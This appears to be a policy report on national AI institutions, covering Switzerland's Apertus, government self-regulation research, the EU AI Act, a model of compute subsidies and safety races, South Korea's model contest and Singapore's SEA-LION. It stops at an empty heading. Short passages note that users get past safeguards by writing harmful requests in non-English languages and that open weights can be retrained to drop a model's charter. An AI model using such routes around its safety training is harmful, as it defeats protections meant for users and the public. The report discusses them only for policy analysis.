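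The team trained Apertus on 4,096 chips of Alps, a public supercomputer. According to Sanders and Schneier, who interviewed one of the project's leaders, the final training run took 6 million chip-hours, and the whole project perhaps 10 million. At commercial prices that would have cost between $36 million and $100 million, at most a fifth of the $500 million that Abecassis and colleagues give for the leading training run of 2025. About 20 researchers spent much of their time on Apertus for six months, and some 80 others contributed less.

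The Apertus team was unusually careful about training data. Many website owners now post a file asking AI developers not to copy their content, but the standard collections of training text often predate these requests. The team checked the original websites for current requests and removed more than 2.5 million documents. Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that does this. However, the team does not pay the people whose work it uses.

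The team also wrote a Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles cover topics such as privacy, personal autonomy and human agency. To train Apertus to follow the charter, they asked it questions on controversial subjects, had a second model score its answers against the charter, and rewarded the answers that scored high. The second model was Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so training the Swiss public model on Swiss values depended on a foreign company's commercial model. The team also surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, whose average agreement with the charter's principles was 97%. That is encouraging, but few people object to privacy and autonomy in general, and it is harder to decide what to do when they conflict with something else.

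On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, Apertus scored 69.6%, while GPT-5 scored over 92%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Apertus scored 78.1%, while the best commercial models scored more than 95%. Sanders and Schneier compare these results to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. A few weeks later, they wrote that Apertus was "roughly a year or two behind" the major companies, but their earlier comparison implies a gap of nearly three years when Apertus was released.

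None of these scores measures safety, such as whether Apertus would help someone plan an attack or how easily a user could get around its training. The charter should influence the model's ordinary answers, but anyone can download the model and train it to ignore the charter. The best reason to think Apertus is fairly safe is that it is weak, so an attacker can easily find a better model. This reason would apply equally to a private model with the same scores.

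Apertus is also a poor example of democratic accountability. Its builders are public employees, but they deliberately kept it largely independent of Swiss political institutions because they wanted to avoid the complication of political input and keep control over their own work. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that the public has less control over Apertus than people expect to have over a public water or electricity company. The builders do plan a wider democratic process for revising the charter.

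Because the Apertus team was independent, no minister could order it to rush, and the model kept its most careful feature, its treatment of data. But voters had little to do with that feature. The team adopted it to comply with the EU's AI Act, even though Switzerland isn't in the EU. So Apertus is better evidence for scientific norms and regulation than for public control.

A carefully built model also protects only the people who use it. Apertus is free to use on a non-profit website, which runs on computing power donated by the Swiss centre, Amazon and public bodies in Australia, Germany and Singapore. Its most notable planned use abroad is in Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The SEA-LION team trained its first versions from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Google and Alibaba, and by February 2026 was preparing a version based on Apertus.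 In Switzerland, the builders want officials to use Apertus, but the public is cautious about AI in government. In a 2025 survey cited by Swissinfo, 23% of people wanted AI in public administration only in exceptional cases, and another 40% only where it clearly adds value.

People who need the strongest model will still go elsewhere, and Apertus does nothing to make the model they choose safer. To narrow the gap with stronger models, the team was working in early 2026 on version 1.5, which was meant to do better in law, medicine and education, handle images, and be more capable of carrying out tasks by itself. A larger version 2.0 was to follow on the same supercomputer. As the model learns to take actions, its mistakes could do more harm than when it only answered questions, and the lack of outside supervision will matter more.

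### When governments regulate governments

If a government both owns and regulates an AI developer, officials may have to punish their own colleagues. There isn't enough experience with public AI labs to know how this usually turns out, but governments have regulated their own companies in other industries for decades.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) assumes that an organisation obeys a rule when breaking it would be worse for the organisation than obeying. It predicts that public bodies will find rules harder to obey than private ones do, and will risk less by breaking them. A private water company can usually recover the cost of a new filter from its customers, but a city's water department needs politicians to approve higher charges. Regulators are also reluctant to fine the department because the money would come from the public they are trying to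 protect, and nobody can close a city's only water supplier.

A public body may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal power company, fought environmental rules blocking its Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative and court decisions, then won an exemption through legislation.

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory by comparing public and private facilities that do similar work under the same American laws. Their Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and their Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They adjusted for differences such as size, past violations, state, and local income and poverty.

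| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| General violation of clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violation of clean air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Violations of health limits for drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Violations of water testing and reporting rules | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
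| Financial penalty after a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The results on violations are consistent, but the absolute differences are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules at some point in a typical year, and about 5% had a high-priority violation. Public ownership raised each figure by around one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports to the federal government, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group, which is plausible because a city incinerator is hard to compare with a private aluminium smelter. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the result for financial penalties is clear.

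Part of this theory applies well to AI. A public lab would need political approval for the extra staff and computing time that safety work requires, and fining it would move money from one public budget to another. A national lab and its regulator could be even closer than a city and a federal agency, since both might report to the same minister. In the United Arab Emirates, the owner and the regulator can be the same person. But a regulator would find it much easier to suspend a public model than a public waterworks, because a city can't manage without water, while Swiss users could replace Apertus in an afternoon.

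Konisky warned against concluding that governments should privatise everything. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), he thinks privatisation can bring problems, including a loss of accountability, and that governments could instead give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

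Nuclear power offers a test of the opposite fear, that the profit motive makes people careless. From the late 1990s, as American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, so a shutdown did them limited financial harm. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

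Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that changed hands with changes at those that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Any industry-wide improvement affects both groups, so it cancels out. Her measures included fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All of these fell at the reactors that changed hands, relative to the others. Those reactors also produced more electricity.

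The improvement may be smaller than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. She had already warned that her estimates were noisy because accidents are rare, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. The most cautious reading is that the sales did no visible harm to safety and may have improved it.

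This study mostly compares private owners under two sets of incentives, although people sometimes cite it as a study of privatisation. The sellers were regulated utilities that already belonged to private investors, according to the abstract of *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019). The study therefore can't show whether a state runs a reactor more safely than a company does.

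International figures on reliability are slightly more relevant to that question. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) reports the share of potential output that reactors lost between 2009 and 2018 to unplanned problems at the plant, such as equipment failures. American reactors, most of them private, lost 1.9%. State-controlled reactors lost less in China (0.9%) and South Korea (1.5%), but far more in France (8.9%). The reactors differ in age and design, and a reliable plant isn't necessarily safe, but the figures don't suggest that either public or private reactors are more reliable everywhere.

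Hausman's explanation for her results is more useful for AI than the results themselves. An unsafe reactor is unprofitable because a strict regulator can shut it down, so owners who want profit have a reason to maintain it well. She adds that the profit motive isn't enough by itself, because the law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, and that an owner might skip repairs at a plant about to close.

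Frontier AI developers mostly lack the first of these incentives. As Britain's experience shows, a testing body can find a fault in a model but have no power to stop its sale. A profit-seeking developer would have much more reason to make its models safe if a regulator could suspend unsafe ones. Hausman's exception for failing plants is also relevant, because a national champion that is running out of money and needs one more release to attract investors has little reason to spend on safety that pays off later.

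### Mistral and the EU AI Act

France and Germany gave an early example of what governments may do for a national champion they don't own. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft of the EU's AI Act with obligations for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. That November, in the last weeks of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such binding rules. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, and foundation model developers to follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first.

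France's champion was Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring. The state investment bank Bpifrance had invested in its first funding round, which raised €105 million. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company, held shares in it and campaigned for lighter rules. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had just announced about $500 million in funding.

Both companies had a lot to gain, because much of the cost of testing and documenting a model is the same for a start-up as for Google and so takes a larger share of a start-up's budget. Mistral also released its early models with open weights, which made it difficult to promise anything about what users would do with them. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate the safety of products rather than the underlying models.

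Mensch's argument has some merit, because a company that makes medical software knows far more about the patients than the model's developer does. But the software company usually can't inspect how the developer trained the model, or fix a fault in it. If the law applied only to products, small companies and hospitals would be legally responsible for faults that only the developer could find.

Lobbying doesn't fully explain the three governments' position. Italy had no comparably prominent company to protect, and many officials sincerely feared that Europe would regulate an industry it didn't yet have. But the proposal would have applied to every developer, so the governments were ready to free OpenAI and Google from the same binding rules in order to spare Mistral and Aleph Alpha some expense.

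They got only part of what they wanted. The final Act of 2024, which followed a deal in December 2023, has binding rules for all general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models above that threshold must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can still use codes of practice to show that they comply.

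The threshold was far above any model that Mistral had released by then, and it also excludes Apertus. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by training tokens and then by six, which gives Apertus about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, less than two-thirds of the limit. So the strictest rules initially applied to neither the champion nor the public lab, which is reasonable for models of that ability. A problem would arise if a champion trained a model above the threshold and its government then asked for a higher one.

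The episode shows that a government can have a conflict of interest without owning a company, or even holding a large stake in it, though it does not show whether Mistral's models were less safe than others. The governments also could not count on Mistral to remain the kind of company they had defended. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and released its new flagship model without open weights.

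### A model of subsidies and safety

Governments often subsidize a national champion's computing. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) worked out when such a subsidy should make the world safer, using a mathematical model of developers competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology.

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Write x for the compute it spends on performance and y for the compute it spends on safety. Its performance p and safety s are then:

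p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α ÷ p^θ

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The most important number is θ (theta), the strength of the trade-off between performance and safety. If θ is high, more capable systems are much harder to make safe. If it is zero, capability doesn't affect how hard a system is to make safe, and if it is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

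A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. The number s gives the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so the probability is s ÷ (1 + s). In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, and the probability that nobody does, σ (sigma), is all of these probabilities multiplied together. In a second version only the winner can cause one. The winner receives a prize worth 1, a disaster cancels the prize and costs every developer d, and everyone pays for their compute. In the main version, each developer therefore tries to maximise:

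σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

Jensen and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so they used a computer to find the equilibria for many combinations of parameter values. Their conclusions are patterns that held in every case they tried, not mathematical proofs.

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1). Cheaper compute lets it quadruple the compute it uses for both performance and safety. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding disaster halve to 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance, even though it uses four times as much compute for safety. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 93%.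 In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute, but the threshold is the same.

Subsidising just one developer can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the subsidy. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the developer expands and the competition stays close. As the subsidy grows, rivals are left with almost no chance of winning. The favoured developer can then spend its cheap compute on safety, and the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 100%. This assumes that the prize is fixed. If a developer also gains from having a stronger system sooner, it has a reason to keep improving performance even without rivals.

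Who receives the subsidy also matters. When one developer is more productive than the other and the trade-off is strong, subsidising the more productive one is better. Helping the weaker developer brings the two closer together, and each then cuts safety to get ahead. In one example, Jensen and colleagues made one developer twice as productive as the other and let the subsidised developer buy compute at half price. At the highest values of θ, subsidising neither developer was safest.

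Subsidising a cautious developer doesn't necessarily make a disaster less likely. Jensen and colleagues call a developer cautious if it believes that safety is difficult to achieve (that A is low). Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. If the difference is very large and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is safer than subsidising its careless rival, though subsidising neither could be safer still. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious one isn't guaranteed to be safer than subsidising its rival.

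The result can reverse if the cautious developer is instead defined as the one that thinks a disaster would be worse, and so has a higher d. Subsidising that developer may push its less cautious rival into cutting safety. Subsidising the rival would take some pressure off it, and the cautious developer would keep its standards anyway. In many of the cases tested, subsidising the less cautious developer was better.

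These results are discouraging for a modest national champion. It is usually less productive than the leaders, and its government can't afford a subsidy large enough to put them out of the race. A startup can get a million chip-hours from Britain's Sovereign AI fund, which is a sixth of what the Swiss used in the final training run of a model that was years behind. If θ is high, a subsidy is most likely to do harm when it brings the champion closer to the leaders. A champion that stays far behind has little chance of winning and gives the leaders little reason to change their behaviour.

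The model treats compute as the only resource, although people and data matter too. Developers all choose once, at the same time, with full knowledge of the others. They can't enter or leave the race, so the model doesn't directly answer whether a country should found a new developer. Models of races among many teams address that question more directly. The model also assumes that every developer wants to win and values safety only because a disaster would spoil the prize or harm the developer. Jensen and colleagues point out that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. The model therefore describes a champion that must repay its investors fairly well, but it is a poor fit for a public lab like Apertus, which isn't trying to lead.

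Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. A government could attach such a condition to a grant of computing time without owning the company.

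## Why many national institutions might succeed more often than one

The replication claim, that national AI institutions succeed more often when many countries have one, can mean two things. One is that more attempts make it more likely that at least one institution succeeds. The other is that institutions help each other, so each has a better chance than it would have alone. The first could be true even if the institutions ignored each other.

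### More attempts

Suppose ten countries each set up an institution with a 10% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, so one country's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because all ten institutions may need the same chips, copy the same mistaken idea, or aim at a target that the leading companies keep moving. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared problem makes every attempt fail, and that otherwise each institution has an independent 20% chance of success. A single country's chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%.

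| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | The same chance if a common cause dooms all attempts half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

With the common cause of failure, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 50%, and going from ten attempts to twenty adds less than five percentage points. Making one attempt different from the rest would be a better use of the money.

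More attempts don't improve a country's odds that the institution it pays for will succeed. On average one institution in ten succeeds, however many there are, and the other nine countries benefit only if the successful institution shares what it has made. A public AI lab may well share its work, but a national champion with investors to repay has less reason to.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson worked out when it is worth deliberately duplicating research. A sponsor choosing between several designs at the start knows little about how good each will be. Early development is often cheap compared with the later stages, and the sponsor learns a lot from it. In such cases, Nelson advised taking several designs through the early stage, comparing them, and finishing only the most promising. This helps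 most when the first estimates are poor and the early stage is cheap, and each extra design adds less than the one before.

AI development partly fits this description, because a team can try its ideas on small models before paying for a large training run. But Nelson's sponsor stops the losing projects. Ten governments have no common sponsor to do this, so each may pay for its own large training run, and a minister who cancels a national model has to explain the loss to voters. The world could then pay for ten complete projects when ten cheap trials and one or two complete projects would have been enough.

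### Mutual help

If institutions help each other, the average country also benefits. Suppose there are ten institutions, and this help raises each one's chance of success from 10% to 15%. If their results remain independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 65% to 80%, and the average number that succeed rises from 1 to 1.5.

The most obvious way for national institutions to help each other is to share components and data. Schlag (2026), who co-leads the Swiss Apertus project, lists six projects that publish everything needed to rebuild their models. One is American, and the others are from Switzerland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union. A new institution can start from their work. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, writing in the Taipei Times, think that if countries shared their base models, national labs and companies could shift up to 70% of their budget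 for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, to adapting and distributing models. They don't show how they got this figure, but given the expense of pre-training, the saving would be large.

Institutions can also learn from each other's failures if they disclose them. A lab that publishes a failed experiment saves others from repeating it, but a government that has promised a world-class model has a reason to keep quiet about one.

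A third possibility is a joint market, in which governments buy from each other's institutions. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France in July 2025, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide. A product that sells only at home earns little to pay for the next version. A joint market would give each institution more customers, but buying from abroad would be awkward for a minister who had funded a domestic model to create domestic jobs.

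Finally, countries with their own institutions may find it easier to resist foreign pressure. Leslie Teo, who leads Singapore's SEA-LION project, says in Ho's *AI Even Knows When to Eat Durian* that suppliers don't overcharge Singapore because they know it would walk away. His team mostly adapts foreign models now, but it could train one from scratch again if it had to. Teo is describing his own project, so he may overstate its effect. If several countries had this ability, a country under pressure could also turn to a friendly country's model. But having many institutions doesn't guarantee protection. Several countries already had evaluation bodies when the British one lost access to Anthropic's newest model in September 2026.

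All four kinds of help require countries to do more than set up institutions. They have to publish their work, buy from each other or support each other in a dispute.

Sharing also makes attempts more alike. Suppose ten institutions adopt the same base model. There is a 50% chance that the model has a flaw that ruins all their projects, and if it doesn't, each project has a 30% chance of success. Sharing then raises each institution's chance of success from 10% to 15%, but lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 65% to about 49% (0.5 × (1 − 0.7^10)). The two versions of the replication claim can therefore conflict, and a government that relies on both should explain how it would keep some of the attempts separate.

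### Waiting for others to go first

Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem in federations, where states or provinces can try policies and learn from each other. The American judge Louis Brandeis praised this arrangement in 1932, comparing a state that tries a new policy to a laboratory. Susan Rose-Ackerman was more doubtful in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A politician who tries something new may lose office if it fails, and if it succeeds, politicians elsewhere can copy it without having taken the risk. Each has a reason to wait for the others, so there are fewer experiments than everyone would like.

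Waiting is especially tempting in AI because open-weight models are free to download. A government might reasonably see little reason to train its own model when Switzerland or Alibaba will give it one. But if every government thinks this way, there will be far fewer independent attempts than national institutions.

In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad built a mathematical model of districts that choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. The districts want different policies but can learn from each other's results. They would do best by choosing fairly similar experiments, because a result is more useful to a neighbour that wants a similar policy. Left alone, each district instead chooses a policy too far from its neighbours' preferences, which discourages them from waiting for its results and copying the policy.

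This is compatible with Nelson's theory, which favours variety because the sponsor can use whichever design turns out best, whereas a district may have little use for a policy designed for somewhere very different. Similarly, ten methods for finding faults in AI models are valuable because any country can adopt the best one, but countries would learn much less from ten incompatible systems for hospital records. Some differences are also useful in themselves, since a model that is good at Thai serves Thais even if it doesn't help Norwegians.

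Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let the districts experiment first and have the central government impose a common policy afterwards. Each district therefore competes to have its policy chosen, which gives it a reason to experiment and to pick something others could accept. Countries have no central government above them, although a widely used technical standard might have a similar effect.

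### One success or one accident

More attempts help when one success serves everyone, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer called a best-shot problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). They hurt when a single failure harms everyone, which he called a weakest-link problem. He imagined a low island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. If one wall is too low, the sea floods the whole island, however high the others are.

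Much safety research is a best-shot problem. If one institution finds a reliable way to detect hidden faults in a model and publishes it, the others can use it even if their own work failed. A good test can also be useful outside the country where it was made. SEA-LION's team created SEA-HELM, which ranks models by how well they handle South-East Asian languages and cultures. Teo told Ho that once such a ranking exists, companies such as Google, Anthropic and Alibaba improve their models to do well on it.

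Preventing a catastrophic accident is a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten projects each build a system powerful enough to cause a disaster beyond its own country, and each has a 2% chance of causing one. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Sharing safety methods could reduce each project's risk, but that risk would have to fall to about 0.2% for the ten together to be as safe as one project at 2%. This calculation assumes the projects don't affect each other's caution, but competition could make them less careful.

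The balance between success and disaster also gets worse with each added project. If ten such projects each have a 10% chance of success and a 2% chance of disaster, the first adds ten percentage points to the chance that somebody succeeds and two to the chance of a disaster. The tenth adds fewer than four points to the chance of success but still adds about 1.7 to the chance of disaster. The world already has several frontier developers, so a new national one is closer to the tenth project than to the first.

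A shared cause of failure also changes these figures. If all ten projects used the same faulty component, disasters would happen on fewer occasions, but more of those occasions would involve several at once.

The dispute about replication is therefore partly about what countries would replicate. A tenth frontier developer adds another chance of a serious accident, but a tenth evaluation body may find something the other nine missed, and it adds little danger as long as it keeps its tests contained. Every country also needs somebody to do work such as repairing hospital software, which protects a hospital's own patients whether or not anyone else does the same.

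### South Korea's contest

South Korea has tried something close to Nelson's scheme, with the government as sponsor. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Fifteen groups applied, and in August the government chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

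In the first evaluation, in January 2026, NC AI fell short on performance. Naver Cloud performed well, but the science ministry eliminated it for breaking a rule that teams must train their models from scratch. Naver had used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, which converts images into a form the model can use. According to KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*, the company said reusing a proven encoder was normal in the industry and that it had already disclosed the choice in a technical report. Someone had also accused Upstage of using a Chinese model, but withdrew the claim and apologised.

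The ministry wanted protection from future changes to foreign licences, and argued that a team could reuse a design only if it reset the parameters and trained them again. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*, some researchers objected that the rule would exclude teams that couldn't afford to build everything themselves, and others wondered whether an American encoder would have caused as much trouble. Lee Kyoung-jun, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thought the real issue was whether legal or proprietary limits could restrict a model's independent use.

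The from-scratch rule makes sense if the purpose is to have attempts that don't all depend on one foreign company, but less sense if the purpose is to give each team the best chance, because it forbids using existing components, the cheapest form of help. Lee's test would be a better compromise because it would allow components with permanent, unrestricted licences, although it wouldn't protect a team from a fault hidden in one.

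Naver had built its own encoder by March, according to *Naver Replaces China's Qwen Encoder* (Kwak, 2026). Naver trained it on Korean text from the start, so it links a picture of a *hareubang*, a traditional statue from Jeju Island, to the Korean word. Foreign encoders had recognized only a "stone statue". The controversy probably encouraged this work, though Naver might have done it anyway.

With only three teams left, the ministry offered another place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, all declined, and the place went to a startup, Motif Technologies. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), an industry insider said many companies saw limited returns for the risk. A public failure can hurt a company's hiring and fundraising, so companies face a commercial form of Rose-Ackerman's problem.

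In January, LG had scored highest on benchmarks and with both experts and users. But in the second evaluation, in August, its model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, while SK Telecom's scored 35, Upstage's 37 and Motif's 47. The ministry said that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and was the best from outside the United States and China.

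This reversal is the contest's best evidence for running several attempts. If the government had backed only its January favourite, it would have ended up with the lowest of the four scores in August. The highest score came from a company outside the original five. The first ranking used different tests, which may explain some of the change. But Nelson's argument starts from this kind of uncertainty about which project is best.

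The government then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and users' assessments for 25, and the ministry said that Motif had done less well on usability, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The best and worst teams were only four points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in expert reviews and five in users' assessments, and a different team came first in each. Motif formally objected and asked for its detailed scores, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026).

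The ministry had a reasonable case for its weighting, because a model can do well on tests and still be hard to use. Some critics also suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests, although Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation (Ahn, 2026, *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams*). The ministry's refusal to publish detailed scores is harder to defend. The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that publishing them might harm Motif, but without them other teams can't learn much from its elimination.

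The decision also shows an advantage of having many governments choose rather than one. All the Korean teams depended on a single ministry's judgement. If ten governments had been choosing, one of the others might have kept Motif.

The ranking may have changed again since. Lee Seung-woo reports in *LG AI's K-EXAONE 2.0 Has Caught Up With China's DeepSeek* that LG had an improved model by November, and that by LG's own measurements the average result across 24 tests had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. The government will choose two finalists in February 2027 and offer them the first chance to join a new programme for frontier models.

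That programme has a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia chips (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). By comparison, the ministry valued six months of chips for the three remaining teams at about 120 billion won. If the finalists do join, the government will have compared several teams for a small fraction of the cost of the next stage, much as Nelson recommended.

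But no team reached the original target, and they all missed it for much the same reason. The ministry acknowledged that the AI landscape had changed dramatically, particularly after Anthropic's Mythos appeared. In early December an Upstage model scored 14 on a new version of the index, SK Telecom's 9 and LG's 8, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 66, according to ITHome's *South Korea Says Its Own AI Reaches 90% of Foreign Paid Services*. Motif wasn't in that ranking. SK Telecom's A.X-K2 had scored 35 in August, so the new version is clearly much harder and the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but the gap within the December ranking is still very large.

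The Korean teams were thus much closer to the common-cause example than to the independent-chances one. Five more teams with similar budgets would probably have missed the target too. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, similarly suggested in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) that the government might do better to concentrate its resources on the frontier programme, because companies and public bodies would prefer a frontier model once they had one.

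National institutions look more successful if success means producing useful models and skilled people. Teams that left the national model contest have since taken their technology into defence, shipbuilding and robotics, according to *After the National Model Contest* (Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026). Several projects can succeed in this way at once because a shipyard and a hospital can use different models.

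### SEA-LION and its foreign foundations

Unlike South Korea, which has a from-scratch rule, Singapore now adapts foreign models for SEA-LION, one of two national language models in a S$70 million state programme (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). The SEA-LION team has changed supplier repeatedly. After using Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, it adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in November 2025 with Alibaba's technical support (TechNode, 2025, *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen*). In May 2026 it used newer versions of Qwen and Gemma, and in September it used Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

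This approach takes little compute. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the team's technical report, describes using 32 chips for 187 hours to give the larger Nemotron model extra pre-training on South-East Asian languages and other material. That is about 6,000 chip-hours, a thousandth of what the final training run of Apertus needed, although that figure excludes the later stages of training. Over all the stages, the model's score on SEA-HELM rose from 49.3 to 63.4.

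Singapore has also used the work of another national institution. In February 2026 the team released a version of Apertus that it had trained on 6.4 million examples for South-East Asian users, according to Featherless AI's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026). Public money paid for both the base model, in Switzerland, and the adaptation, in Singapore. This is the clearest example so far of one country's institution improving another's chances, although the model has only 8 billion parameters.

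Adapting a model also means inheriting its faults. Nemotron's tokenizer, which divides text into short pieces before the model processes it, works badly for some South-East Asian languages. It divides Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, so the model can handle less text at once and learns less from the same amount of training. The team kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing other parts of the model, and found that extra training data couldn't fully make up for the problem. The larger model still improved a lot in Tamil. The team published the problem, which gave other countries a reason to check the tokenizer before choosing a base model.

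Other projects inherit faults in the same way. *OpenSeal* (2026) examined three notable models for South-East Asia, SEA-LION v3.5, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, all of which started from existing open-weight models. South Korean developers outside the national contest also build on existing models. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that, of the 1,845 models these developers published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% used a Chinese base and only 14.9% a Korean one. Qwen alone was the base for 46.8%. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023.

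If someone found a serious hidden fault in Qwen, Singapore's team and nearly half of these Korean projects might have to deal with it at the same time. A licence change would probably cause harm more slowly, because developers can generally keep using the versions they have already downloaded, but they might have to accept new terms to get the next one. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that companies earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models already need a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer its Kimi K3.

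Projects that build on the same base model can also share repairs. Most developers do their safety training in English, so users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by asking for something harmful in another language. Thian's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes SEA-Guard, a filter that Singapore's team built to catch such requests in South-East Asian languages. Anyone whose model has the same weakness could benefit from a similar filter, but each project has to install it, whereas projects inherit faults in the base model automatically.

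Singapore's SEA-LION has some protection because it draws on several suppliers. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, the team could use Google's or Nvidia's. It would struggle much more if American and Chinese companies all stopped, because Apertus is the only base model it has recently used from anywhere else, and Apertus is well behind the best open-weight models. For countries worried about their projects all failing together, another strong public base model would probably be worth more than another adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen.

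## When separate efforts are too small or incompatible

Singapore could adapt Apertus only because Switzerland could afford to develop it. Many national AI budgets are too small to produce a strong base model, and some of the money pays for work that a neighbouring country has already done. These are examples of fragmentation, where projects are too small, too similar or incompatible.

These faults have different remedies. Countries whose budgets are too small for a useful result can pool their money. Countries that duplicate each other's work can publish what they make and keep their budgets separate. Countries whose products are incompatible, and so hard to combine or switch between, need a common standard, which costs little but limits how freely each country can design its own product.

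### Budgets below the threshold

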